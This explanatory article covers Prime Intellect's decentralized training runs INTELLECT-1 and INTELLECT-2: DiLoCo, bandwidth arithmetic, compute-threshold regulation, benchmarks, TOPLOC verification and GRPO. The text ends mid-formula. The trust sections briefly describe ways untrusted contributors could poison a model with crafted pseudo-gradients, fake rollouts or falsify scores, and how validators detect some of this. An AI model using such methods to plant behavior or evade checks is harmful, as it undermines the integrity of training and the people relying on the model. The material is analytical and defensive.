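# INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: training language models over the internet

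## Why training a model over the internet is hard

INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that the San Francisco company Prime Intellect trained on computers in many places. INTELLECT-1, finished in November 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025 and is an existing 32-billion-parameter model that the company improved by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In both runs, the computers belonged to many independent owners and were connected over the ordinary internet, an unusual approach called decentralized training. Developers normally train a large model inside one data center, or across a few sites that a single company runs and connects with its own fiber (multi-data-center training).

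Decentralized training has drawn attention outside engineering because many proposals for regulating AI depend on it staying far behind the most advanced models, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

### Prime Intellect

Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann introduced Prime Intellect in April 2024. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, reported Weisser's complaint that university researchers lack computing power while the large companies that have it work in secret. Prime Intellect (2024) published a plan with four steps. It would gather chips from many providers into one marketplace, write software that could train a single model across them, use that software to train open models with anyone who wanted to contribute,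 and launch a protocol under which the contributors would own the models together. The INTELLECT runs belong to the middle of that plan. In *INTELLECT–1*, the launch post for the first run, Prime Intellect said its goal was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) is open-source.

Axios (2026) reported in July that investors had valued Prime Intellect at a billion dollars, and Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, described it as an AI cloud company. It sells computing power and tools for reinforcement learning. Under the 2024 plan, everyone who had helped with a model would own it, but Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* describes models as owned by the customers who train them on their own data.

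### How pretraining works, and how to share it out

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it assigned to the actual next token, the higher the loss, which measures the model's error.

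Software then works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. Each pass through this loop, on a batch that may hold millions of tokens, is a training step. A pretraining run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

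No single machine could do this for a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. The most important method here is data parallelism, in which every node (one machine, or a small group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients through an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every node the same result. They all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical and match what one machine would have produced from the whole batch.

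The catch is that they must do this at every step.

### The bandwidth problem

A 10-billion-parameter model has 10 billion gradient values. At 32 bits each, they total 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, for every node to send at every step. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), Prime Intellect's own account of the run, puts the bandwidth between nodes at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. Networks inside data centers carry up to 3.2 terabits per second between nodes. Each INTELLECT-1 node was a server with eight H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI work, and took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps, or roughly 23 seconds a step.

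Those figures are enough to work out what plain data parallelism would have looked like, if nodes sent their gradients once per step and computed nothing while sending:

| Link between nodes | Time to send 40 GB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, 500 megabits per second | 640 seconds | about 3% |
| Internet, 4 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | about 22% |
| Data center, 3.2 terabits per second | 0.1 seconds | over 99% |

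The last column shows compute utilization. At 3%, the owner of an expensive server is paying mostly for idle time. The 640 seconds is a minimum, since each node also has to receive the combined result. Epoch AI therefore counts the traffic twice, once for the upload and once for the download, which would double the time.

Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and estimates that training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over such links would take around 5,000 years. The run needs some 235,000 updates, and each would take about eight days.

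Splitting the same batch among more nodes does not help, because each node has less to compute per step while the gradient stays the same size, so the nodes spend a larger share of the time waiting. Giving each node much more text to process before each update helps up to a point, but a model needs many updates as well as a lot of text, and very large batches yield few updates for the computing they use.

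### DiLoCo: talk less often

The way out that Prime Intellect chose came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), let each node go on updating its own copy of the model for a long stretch before it exchanges anything. The idea descends from federated averaging, which researchers devised for training a shared model on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data. There are two optimizers, one inside the other, and a round goes like this:

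1. Every node starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each node takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data with AdamW, and sends nothing to the others. These are the inner steps. Douillard and colleagues set *H* to 500 by default.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce.
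5. A second optimizer treats that average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. This is the outer step. Every node takes a copy of the result, and the next round begins.

Write $\theta^{(t-1)}$ for the shared weights before round *t*, $\theta_i^{(t)}$ for the weights that node *i* reaches after its *H* inner steps, and *k* for the number of nodes. Then the averaging in step 4 is

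$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

and the outer step is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

The difference is old weights minus new weights because optimizers subtract gradients, so subtracting it moves the weights toward the new values.

Douillard and colleagues use Nesterov momentum for the outer optimizer. It keeps a running total of past pseudo-gradients, in which older ones gradually fade, and moves the weights by a mixture of that total and the latest pseudo-gradient, so updates grow when their direction persists from round to round. Suppose a weight starts at 2.00 and two nodes bring it to 1.90 and 1.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average would give 1.92, the average of the two nodes' values. With Nesterov momentum at the paper's settings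 (a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9), the first outer step instead moves the weight to about 1.894, slightly past both nodes' values.

The saving is easy to see. Ordinary data parallelism over *N* steps needs *N* exchanges, and DiLoCo needs *N*/*H*. A pseudo-gradient has one number per weight, just like a gradient, so each message is as big as before and the total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. With *H* at 100, the 640-second transfer comes once every 38 minutes of computing, and the chips are busy about 78% of the time instead of 3%. With *H* at 500 the figure would be about 95%. (This is arithmetic from the link speed, before any attempt to shrink the messages themselves.)

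DiLoCo lets the nodes' weights drift apart for *H* steps as each node trains on its own data, whereas plain data parallelism keeps them identical. DiLoCo then averages the weights, but the average of several good sets of weights is not guaranteed to be good. When *H* = 1 and the inner optimizer is simple gradient descent, the method is the same as ordinary data parallelism. At the other extreme, the nodes train alone until the end and average once. Only experiments can show how large *H* can be before the model suffers.

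DiLoCo also requires extra memory. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), an open-source version of the method, keeps two copies of the weights on each node because the old ones are needed to compute the pseudo-gradient. DiLoCo still uses data parallelism between nodes, so every node must hold the entire model. For a model of 10 billion parameters, that rules out most home computers.

### Machines that fail and owners nobody knows

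Epoch AI regards bandwidth as the most important obstacle but lists two others. The first is that the machines are unreliable. The operator of a data center chooses its servers, keeps them alike and repairs them. Over the internet, a node can crash, lose its connection or leave, and a fast link can turn slow for no apparent reason. An all-reduce needs a contribution from every participant, so one unresponsive machine can hold up the rest. The basic DiLoCo algorithm also assumes that all nodes work at the same pace, as Douillard and colleagues acknowledge. When they don't, the fast ones sit idle until the slowest has finished its *H* steps.

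Data parallelism at least lets training continue when a node drops out. Every node has the whole model, so no part of it is lost, and the remaining nodes can still average their updates. A new node needs a copy of the current weights and the optimizers' running averages, which at this scale means downloading tens of gigabytes before it can contribute.

The other obstacle is trust, because averaging doesn't check what each node sends. If a node sends random numbers, or numbers its owner chose to plant some behavior in the model, the shared weights move by 1/*k* of whatever it sent, which is still a large change if the numbers are large enough. Owners may also fake work to collect rewards. Prime Intellect's founding plan promised rewards for contributed computing power, and a made-up pseudo-gradient takes almost no computation to produce. The obvious test is to repeat the node's work and compare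 the results, but this at least doubles the computation.

Epoch AI expects neither unreliable machines nor lack of trust to stop decentralized training from growing. It cites systems that already cope with unreliable machines but gives no such examples for trust, and its judgement about trust looks less secure, at least for runs that anyone may join.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

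Developers now commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests. This stage also uses a great deal of computing. The model generates many attempts at each problem, called rollouts, with its reasoning written out. The program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This suits scattered machines much better than pretraining does, because generating rollouts takes a large part of the computing and involves no gradients. A node can download the weights, work alone and send back text, which is tiny compared with 40 gigabytes. The node doesn't need the latest weights either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI describes it, the rollouts come from a version of the model that is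 often two to five updates old, so nodes can keep working while new weights are sent to them.

### Why governments count computing power

Regulating the most capable AI systems requires some way of finding out who is building them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes computing power the best means available. A handful of companies dominate the supply chain, whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, and operations are easy to count. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since one with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. This argument relies on computing power being concentrated, though, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that decentralized training might undermine detectability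 if it became more viable.

Rules of this kind usually take the form of a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has extra duties; the European Union's AI Act contains one. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For a standard language model, a simple rule gives the total:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

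The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight per token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to the gradient takes about four more. By this estimate, training INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP. EU guidance also treats compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

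In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) see an advantage in this figure because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it. They also warn that it is an imperfect proxy, since better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. The figure does not depend on where the chips are, so a developer who spreads a run over three continents has the same duties as one who trains in a single building, but a regulator would have a harder time noticing the run.

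## INTELLECT-1: a 10-billion-parameter model trained on three continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from 10 October to 22 November 2024. The run started on 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14 at a time, or 112 H100 chips, in data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty contributors provided the machines, including AI companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI and individuals credited only by an online handle. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later run that anyone could join, points out that all of INTELLECT-1's contributors were on an approved list. Prime Intellect could therefore mostly set aside the problem of whether contributors could be trusted.

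INTELLECT-1 has the design of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with extra layers. Of its trillion training tokens, 55% came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rest from other web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant until the last fifth of the run. This schedule left the final number of tokens open, because nobody knew in advance how much computing the contributors would give. Prime Intellect released the weights on 29 November under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

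### How PRIME divided the work

Prime Intellect wrote its own training software, PRIME, which splits, or shards, one copy of the model across the eight chips in each server. Each chip holds an eighth of the weights and of the optimizer's running averages, and fetches the other parts from its neighbors when it needs them. The fast links inside a server keep these transfers quick. Between servers, which communicate over the internet, PRIME uses DiLoCo, and each chip exchanges pseudo-gradients only with the chips that hold the same eighth in other servers. DiLoCo requires a second copy of the weights, which PRIME keeps in the server's ordinary memory so that it takes up no memory on the chips.

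Jaghouar and colleagues put the reduction in communication at 400 times. Exchanging updates only once every 100 inner steps gives a factor of 100. PRIME also made each message four times smaller by sending every number as an 8-bit integer instead of using 32 bits.

For each block of weights, PRIME finds the mean and standard deviation of the pseudo-gradient, takes the range within six standard deviations of the mean, and divides it into 256 equal buckets, the most that eight bits can distinguish. It then sends the bucket number, and the receiving node looks up the average value in that bucket. Each node converts what it receives back to 32 bits before adding, and rounds again only to pass the result on, because errors would accumulate if nodes added the rounded numbers together. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding the changes to the weights does less harm than rounding the weights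 themselves. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second 10-billion-parameter model without the rounding.

The nodes carried out the all-reduce in a ring, in which each one passes pieces of its update to the next until everyone has the full average. The slowest link in the ring sets the pace for all of them. Early in the run, fast links sometimes turned slow and spoiled a good ring, so PRIME began measuring the bandwidth between nodes continuously and choosing the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible:

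$$\max_{C}\ \min_{(u,v)\in C} w(u,v)$$

Here *C* is a ring that visits every node once, and *w*(*u*, *v*) is the bandwidth between neighbors *u* and *v*. Choosing the ring is a variant of the traveling salesperson problem, and a computer can solve it quickly for 14 nodes.

### Joining, leaving and crashing

A new node downloaded the current weights and optimizer state directly from a node already in the run. PRIME could let the other nodes keep training during the download, with the new node skipping the current round and contributing zeros at the next outer step. This worked, but the loss jumped slightly in the new node's first steps, so the team paused every node during the download instead. Each pause lasted 30 to 60 minutes, which was acceptable because new nodes joined only every few days.

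To detect failures, PRIME had each node send a signal every two seconds and removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during an all-reduce, the others retried the operation without it. Jaghouar and colleagues did not solve a harder case, in which only some of a single server's connections failed. The server's eight chips could then have different lists of which nodes were still in the run.

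At one point 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together. Losing a third of the nodes at once can destabilize training, so the team chose to go back to a saved checkpoint. INTELLECT-1 is therefore good evidence that DiLoCo tolerates gradual changes in membership when engineers are watching and can step in if a change is too abrupt. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team addressed the same weakness by having a central server combine updates from whichever groups of chips have reported, without waiting for the rest. In their simulation of 2.4 million failure-prone chips, eight groups spent 80% of the time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group.

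### How busy the chips were

Every round began with 38 minutes of computing. The exchange that followed took longer as the nodes spread out:

| Location of nodes | Median time to communicate | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

In the worldwide setup, the chips trained for 38 minutes (2,280 seconds) out of 2,749 seconds, or 83% of the time, and spent the other 17% waiting. Elsewhere in the same report, Jaghouar and colleagues write that communication took 2 to 10% of the total time, which cannot be right for this setup. The measured medians are the safer guide, though some worldwide exchanges took up to twice the median. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes the overhead as minimal, which is fair only for nodes within the United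 States.

Utilization also leaves out delays other than communication. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had around 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At the worldwide pace of 46 minutes a round, that would take 30 days, but the run took 42. This rough calculation leaves 12 days, which presumably went on downloads for new nodes, saving checkpoints and recovering from failures. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that demonstrations of decentralized training don't usually report their total cost, and recommends comparing it in dollars with the cost of centralized training.

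### Benchmarks without a twin

DiLoCo changes the training itself, so a busy chip can still improve the model less than it would in a data center. To see whether this had made the model worse, Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with older open models of similar size. The table below gives results on three of their benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge tests school science. The FLOP column counts six operations per parameter per token.

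| Model | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

Training INTELLECT-1 took more compute than training LLaMA-7B and less than training LLaMA-13B. Its scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge fall between theirs, roughly where one would expect, but on HellaSwag it scores about six points below LLaMA-7B.

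It is tempting to call those six points the price of decentralization, but the comparison can't support that. Meta trained the LLaMA models on different text with a different tokenizer. More than half of INTELLECT-1's data was educational, which may well help with exam questions and do little for everyday scenes. Isolating the effect of decentralization would take a twin, meaning the same model trained on the same tokens in one data center. Prime Intellect did not train one, so its statement that the method delivers "comparable performance" at this scale has no direct test behind it. (The chat version of INTELLECT-1 scored 49.9 on MMLU, but the team had used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model, to improve it.)

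Later comparisons have the same limitation. Lidin and colleagues retested INTELLECT-1 without giving it example questions first, and found that it scored 32.7 on MMLU against 41.7 for LLaMA-2-7B. They acknowledge that their comparisons with centralized models are not fully controlled, and LLaMA-2-7B had about 1.4 times the training compute. Epoch AI used the developer's reported results to estimate an overall capability score of about 98, similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model from the same period with similar training compute. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the loss in quality was modest. The result is evidence against a disastrous loss, but a model with about a seventh of the parameters has to process nearly seven times as many tokens to use the same compute, and differences this large could easily hide a penalty of 1.5 times.

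*Agora* (2026) describes a more recent internet run that did have a centralized reference. The run trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, for 40 days on 330 contributors' nodes, most of which had consumer chips. Its loss stayed close to the reference throughout, and it was 63% as efficient as a centralized H100 setup. Because the software is different, these results may not apply to INTELLECT-1.

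### Small models, trained both ways

Researchers have compared DiLoCo with ordinary training, mostly on much smaller models. They call each copy of the model a replica, and each node in INTELLECT-1 held one.

In the original 2023 DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training and trained it for 64,000 more on 8 replicas, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute reached 15.30, but it used an inefficiently large batch, eight times the normal size. Ordinary training did better than DiLoCo, reaching 14.72, when the same compute was spent on eight times as many normal-sized updates.

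They also tried up to 64 replicas, but each replica added data and compute. Going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute by eight and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Prime Intellect repeated the work in 2024 with OpenDiLoCo, this time from scratch. Jaghouar and colleagues reported a perplexity (lower is better) of 13.73 for DiLoCo with 8 replicas and 13.68 for ordinary training, though DiLoCo was well behind at half the training length. At 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo with 4 replicas reached 10.76 when the replicas exchanged updates every 125 steps and 11.14 when they exchanged them every 500. That result may explain why Prime Intellect chose 100 steps for INTELLECT-1, a number it called conservative.

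### How the penalty changes with scale

In the most thorough study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They compared ordinary data parallelism with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, using 30 inner steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter regardless of the number of replicas, so the comparisons hold compute fixed. The researchers tuned the learning rates and batch size for every setup, then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones.

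The differences in loss are small, but loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference can be expensive. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found

$$L \approx 18.129 \times N^{-0.0953}$$

where *L* is the loss and *N* the number of parameters. Because tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of *N*. The extra compute needed to make up for a higher loss is therefore

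$$\text{compute multiplier} \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{DiLoCo}}}{L_{\text{ordinary}}}\right)^{2/0.0953}$$

The exponent is about 21, so making up for a 1% higher loss takes roughly 23% more compute. The last column below shows this formula applied to the results for 8 replicas.

| Parameters | Change in loss, 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute multiplier, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
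| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no run | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no run | |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as models get larger, and with 2 replicas it becomes a small gain. The outer optimizer is also useful on its own. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, beat ordinary training at every size up to 2.4 billion parameters.

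With 4 replicas, though, the penalty stops shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models cross at roughly 4 billion, so DiLoCo on 4 replicas should have been ahead of ordinary training by 10 billion. It was still slightly behind, possibly because of the predicted settings. By the same kind of calculation, 8 replicas should catch up at around 10 billion parameters, but the result with 4 replicas is a reason to treat that prediction with caution.

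Epoch AI draws on this study for its estimate that going from 1 to 8 nodes is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. That is about right for a model of 300 million parameters. At 2.4 billion the factor is 1.25, or 1.35 if the comparison is with single-replica DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, with *M* for the number of replicas:

$$L \approx 19.226 \times N^{-0.0985} \times M^{0.0116}$$

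This gives a factor of 1.6 for 8 replicas. So 1.5 is a fair summary of the whole study, but probably a little high for models with billions of parameters.

No experiment matches INTELLECT-1's combination of 10 billion parameters, 100 inner steps and about ten replicas on average. (Each node processed about a million tokens per step, so a trillion tokens over 93,000 steps gives about ten nodes.) The 10-billion-parameter run with 4 replicas implies about 6% more compute, and the 2.4-billion-parameter run with 8 replicas implies 25 to 35% more. For INTELLECT-1, 10 to 40% extra compute seems a reasonable guess, on top of the time the chips spent waiting.

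### From 8 replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 nodes, an extrapolation it calls naive, and estimates that training would take 6 times the compute of centralized training. This estimate assumes that every doubling of the number of replicas raises the compute required by the same 14% or so. The formula for all DiLoCo runs would give about 9 times.

Newer experiments show that later doublings of the number of replicas raise the loss more than earlier ones. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model on up to 128 replicas with total compute fixed. The loss was 2.4% above ordinary training with 8 replicas, 6.8% with 32 and 16.5% with 128. Going from 64 to 128 replicas raised it by 5%, while the 2025 formula implies 0.8%. By the conversion used above, a 16.5% higher loss is equivalent to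 wasting more than 95% of the compute, a factor of over 20. Epoch AI's trend implies a factor of 2.6.

This was a very small model, and Horoi and colleagues found a lower penalty at 512 million parameters (8.7% with 64 replicas, compared with 10.9% for the smaller model). They also kept the total batch size fixed, so with 128 replicas each one trained on only about 4,000 tokens per step.

The inner optimizer also matters a great deal. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a 512-million-parameter model on 96 replicas. With AdamW, the optimizer that INTELLECT-1 used, the loss was 12% higher than in ordinary training. With a variant of SPlus, a newer optimizer, it was only 2.1% higher. They also had replicas of a smaller model average their weights after every step, which gives them no time to drift apart. With 64 replicas, AdamW's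 loss was still about 10% higher than in ordinary training, so much of the damage must come from something other than infrequent communication. AdamW rescales each gradient, and when many replicas separately rescale noisy gradients from small batches, the average differs from what they would get by averaging first and rescaling once.

Epoch AI's factor of 6 therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. Ten thousand is almost 80 times the largest number of replicas in these tests, and at around 100 replicas the penalty ranges from slight to severe depending on the optimizer and the size of the model. Also, if 10,000 nodes each processed a million tokens per step, as INTELLECT-1's did, a trillion tokens would last about 95 steps, which is less than one round of DiLoCo. The nodes would have to use far smaller batches, so each inner step would give them less computing to do between exchanges.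 A large network would do better to group its machines, because the penalty depends on the number of replicas, and a replica can be a whole cluster with fast internal links, which OpenDiLoCo already supports. For example, 10,000 machines grouped into eight such clusters would face the penalty for eight replicas.

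## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on volunteers' computers

Contributors to INTELLECT-2 generated rollouts, the attempted solutions that reinforcement learning scores and learns from. A single trusted cluster then used the rollouts to update the model's weights. Because only this cluster updated the model, INTELLECT-2 avoided the penalty for averaging many replicas. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of such training runs.

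According to Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090s (graphics cards made for gamers) was enough to contribute, so volunteers did not need data-center hardware. Together the four cards have 96 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model's 62 gigabytes of weights. Updating the weights would have taken several times as much memory, because the gradients and the optimizer's running averages have to be stored too.

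Anyone could join, whereas INTELLECT-1 had an approved list. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, most of them by online handle.

### What stayed centralized

Contributors did about four fifths of the computing but controlled very little of the system. The training cluster was centralized, as were the relay servers that distributed new weights and the orchestrator, a program that assigned tasks and tracked which machines were still running. Trusted validators checked the contributors' work, and a decentralized ledger recorded who had contributed what.

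Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator was a potential single point of failure, and they planned to replace it with a network in which machines find each other. They also considered letting contributors pass the weights among themselves, but this would have revealed contributors' internet addresses to one another and exposed them to attack.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "decentralised" only for training without a central coordinator, and observe that no training protocol has fully achieved this. By that standard, INTELLECT-2 was a centralized training run that let anyone in the world contribute rollouts.

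### One cycle

PRIME-RL, the software for the run, keeps generation and training in separate programs that exchange only files. A cycle has four stages:

1. The training cluster finishes an update and sends the new weights to the contributors through the relay servers.
2. The contributors' machines use those weights to generate answers, and score them.
3. Validators check the rollouts.
4. Once enough rollouts have passed, the cluster uses them for another update.

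SHARDCAST, the system for the first stage, cuts the weights into pieces, and each relay server starts passing pieces on before it has the whole file. Each contributor's machine picks a relay at random, favoring those with a fast and reliable connection, because the fastest relay would clog if everyone used it. After the download, the machine computes a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does. If the checksum is wrong, the machine discards the file and waits for the next version, since a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

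Jaghouar and colleagues give timings for two main experiments. They asked the model for answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens in one and 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in the other, which was the main run.

| Stage | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Generating and checking a full batch | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Updating the weights | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

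If these stages ran one after another, the training cluster would be busy for 22 minutes out of 58 in the first experiment and 21 out of 64 in the second, or about a third of the time. PRIME-RL overlaps them by using asynchronous reinforcement learning, training on rollouts generated with weights that are normally two steps old. Two updates take 42 to 44 minutes, and sending the weights and collecting a batch takes 36 to 43, so a two-step delay is just about long enough to keep the training cluster from waiting.

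But the delay can't make up for a shortage of contributors. In the main run, a batch took 29 minutes to arrive and 21 minutes to use. If contributors had worked on only one batch at a time, the cluster would have been idle for eight minutes per cycle. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time, so successive batches presumably overlapped, but they don't give a utilization percentage, which they did for INTELLECT-1.

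### Checking strangers' work

A contributor who wants credit for little effort could run a smaller model, or the correct model with crudely rounded weights. Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, is designed to catch this. While a machine generates an answer, TOPLOC takes a fingerprint of the model's final hidden states every 32 tokens. The hidden states are the numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The contributor submits the fingerprints with the answer, which commits them to a particular computation. A validator then runs the answer through the correct model and compares the resulting hidden states with the fingerprints.

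TOPLOC can't require an exact match, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. It instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, a fingerprint that stays similar when the input changes a little. This allows for ordinary rounding differences while still detecting the use of a different model.

Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it. A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each one. The validator already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together. The validators also tested only a random sample of the submitted data, and usually finished within a minute. Producing the fingerprints slowed contributors' generation by about 1%.

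A contributor could get around the fingerprints by generating the answer with a small model, then running the finished text through the large one to get genuine hidden states. The validators checked for this by examining the probabilities that the large model gave to the tokens. Most of these are close to 1 when the large model wrote the text, while text from another model adds a second cluster near 0.

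Two other checks dealt with simpler shortcuts. An answer had to reach the maximum length or stop where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1, so contributors couldn't save work by cutting answers short. Each machine's problems were chosen by a formula based on its address and the training step, to keep contributors from picking easy ones. Machines that failed a check were expelled from the pool.

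The scores seem less well protected. Contributors' own machines decided whether each answer was correct, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the scores, which was that they had to fall within set bounds. A contributor who marked wrong answers as right would apparently have passed. They also don't say how many rollouts the validators rejected. The run is good evidence that checking takes little compute, but weaker evidence of how well the checks would withstand a determined attacker.

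### Learning from groups of answers

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained with extensive reinforcement learning. The training set had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 coding challenges. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Code that passed only some of its tests also received 0, so that the model would gain nothing by memorizing the public tests.

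The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below that number:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003 \times |\text{target length} - \text{actual length}|$$

A correct answer that missed its target by 2,000 tokens would earn 0.4 instead of 1.

For each step, contributors generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. The cluster then applied GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compares each answer with the others in its group. In the standard version, an answer's advantage *A* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring length, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer has an advantage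 of about −0.6.

Let *ρ* be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights from the start of the step. GRPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" forces *ρ* into the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε*. With *ε* at 0.2, as in INTELLECT-2, a token in a good answer stops adding to the total once it is 20% more likely than before. This keeps the model from changing too much on the basis of one batch.

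The limit does not work the same way for bad answers. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so that *ρ* is 100, and the advantage is −1. The first expression is −100 and the clipped one is −1.2. The formula takes the smaller, −100, and this one token can swamp the rest of the batch. Jaghouar and colleagues identified such tokens as a major cause of sudden spikes that led models to collapse. They added an upper bound *δ*:

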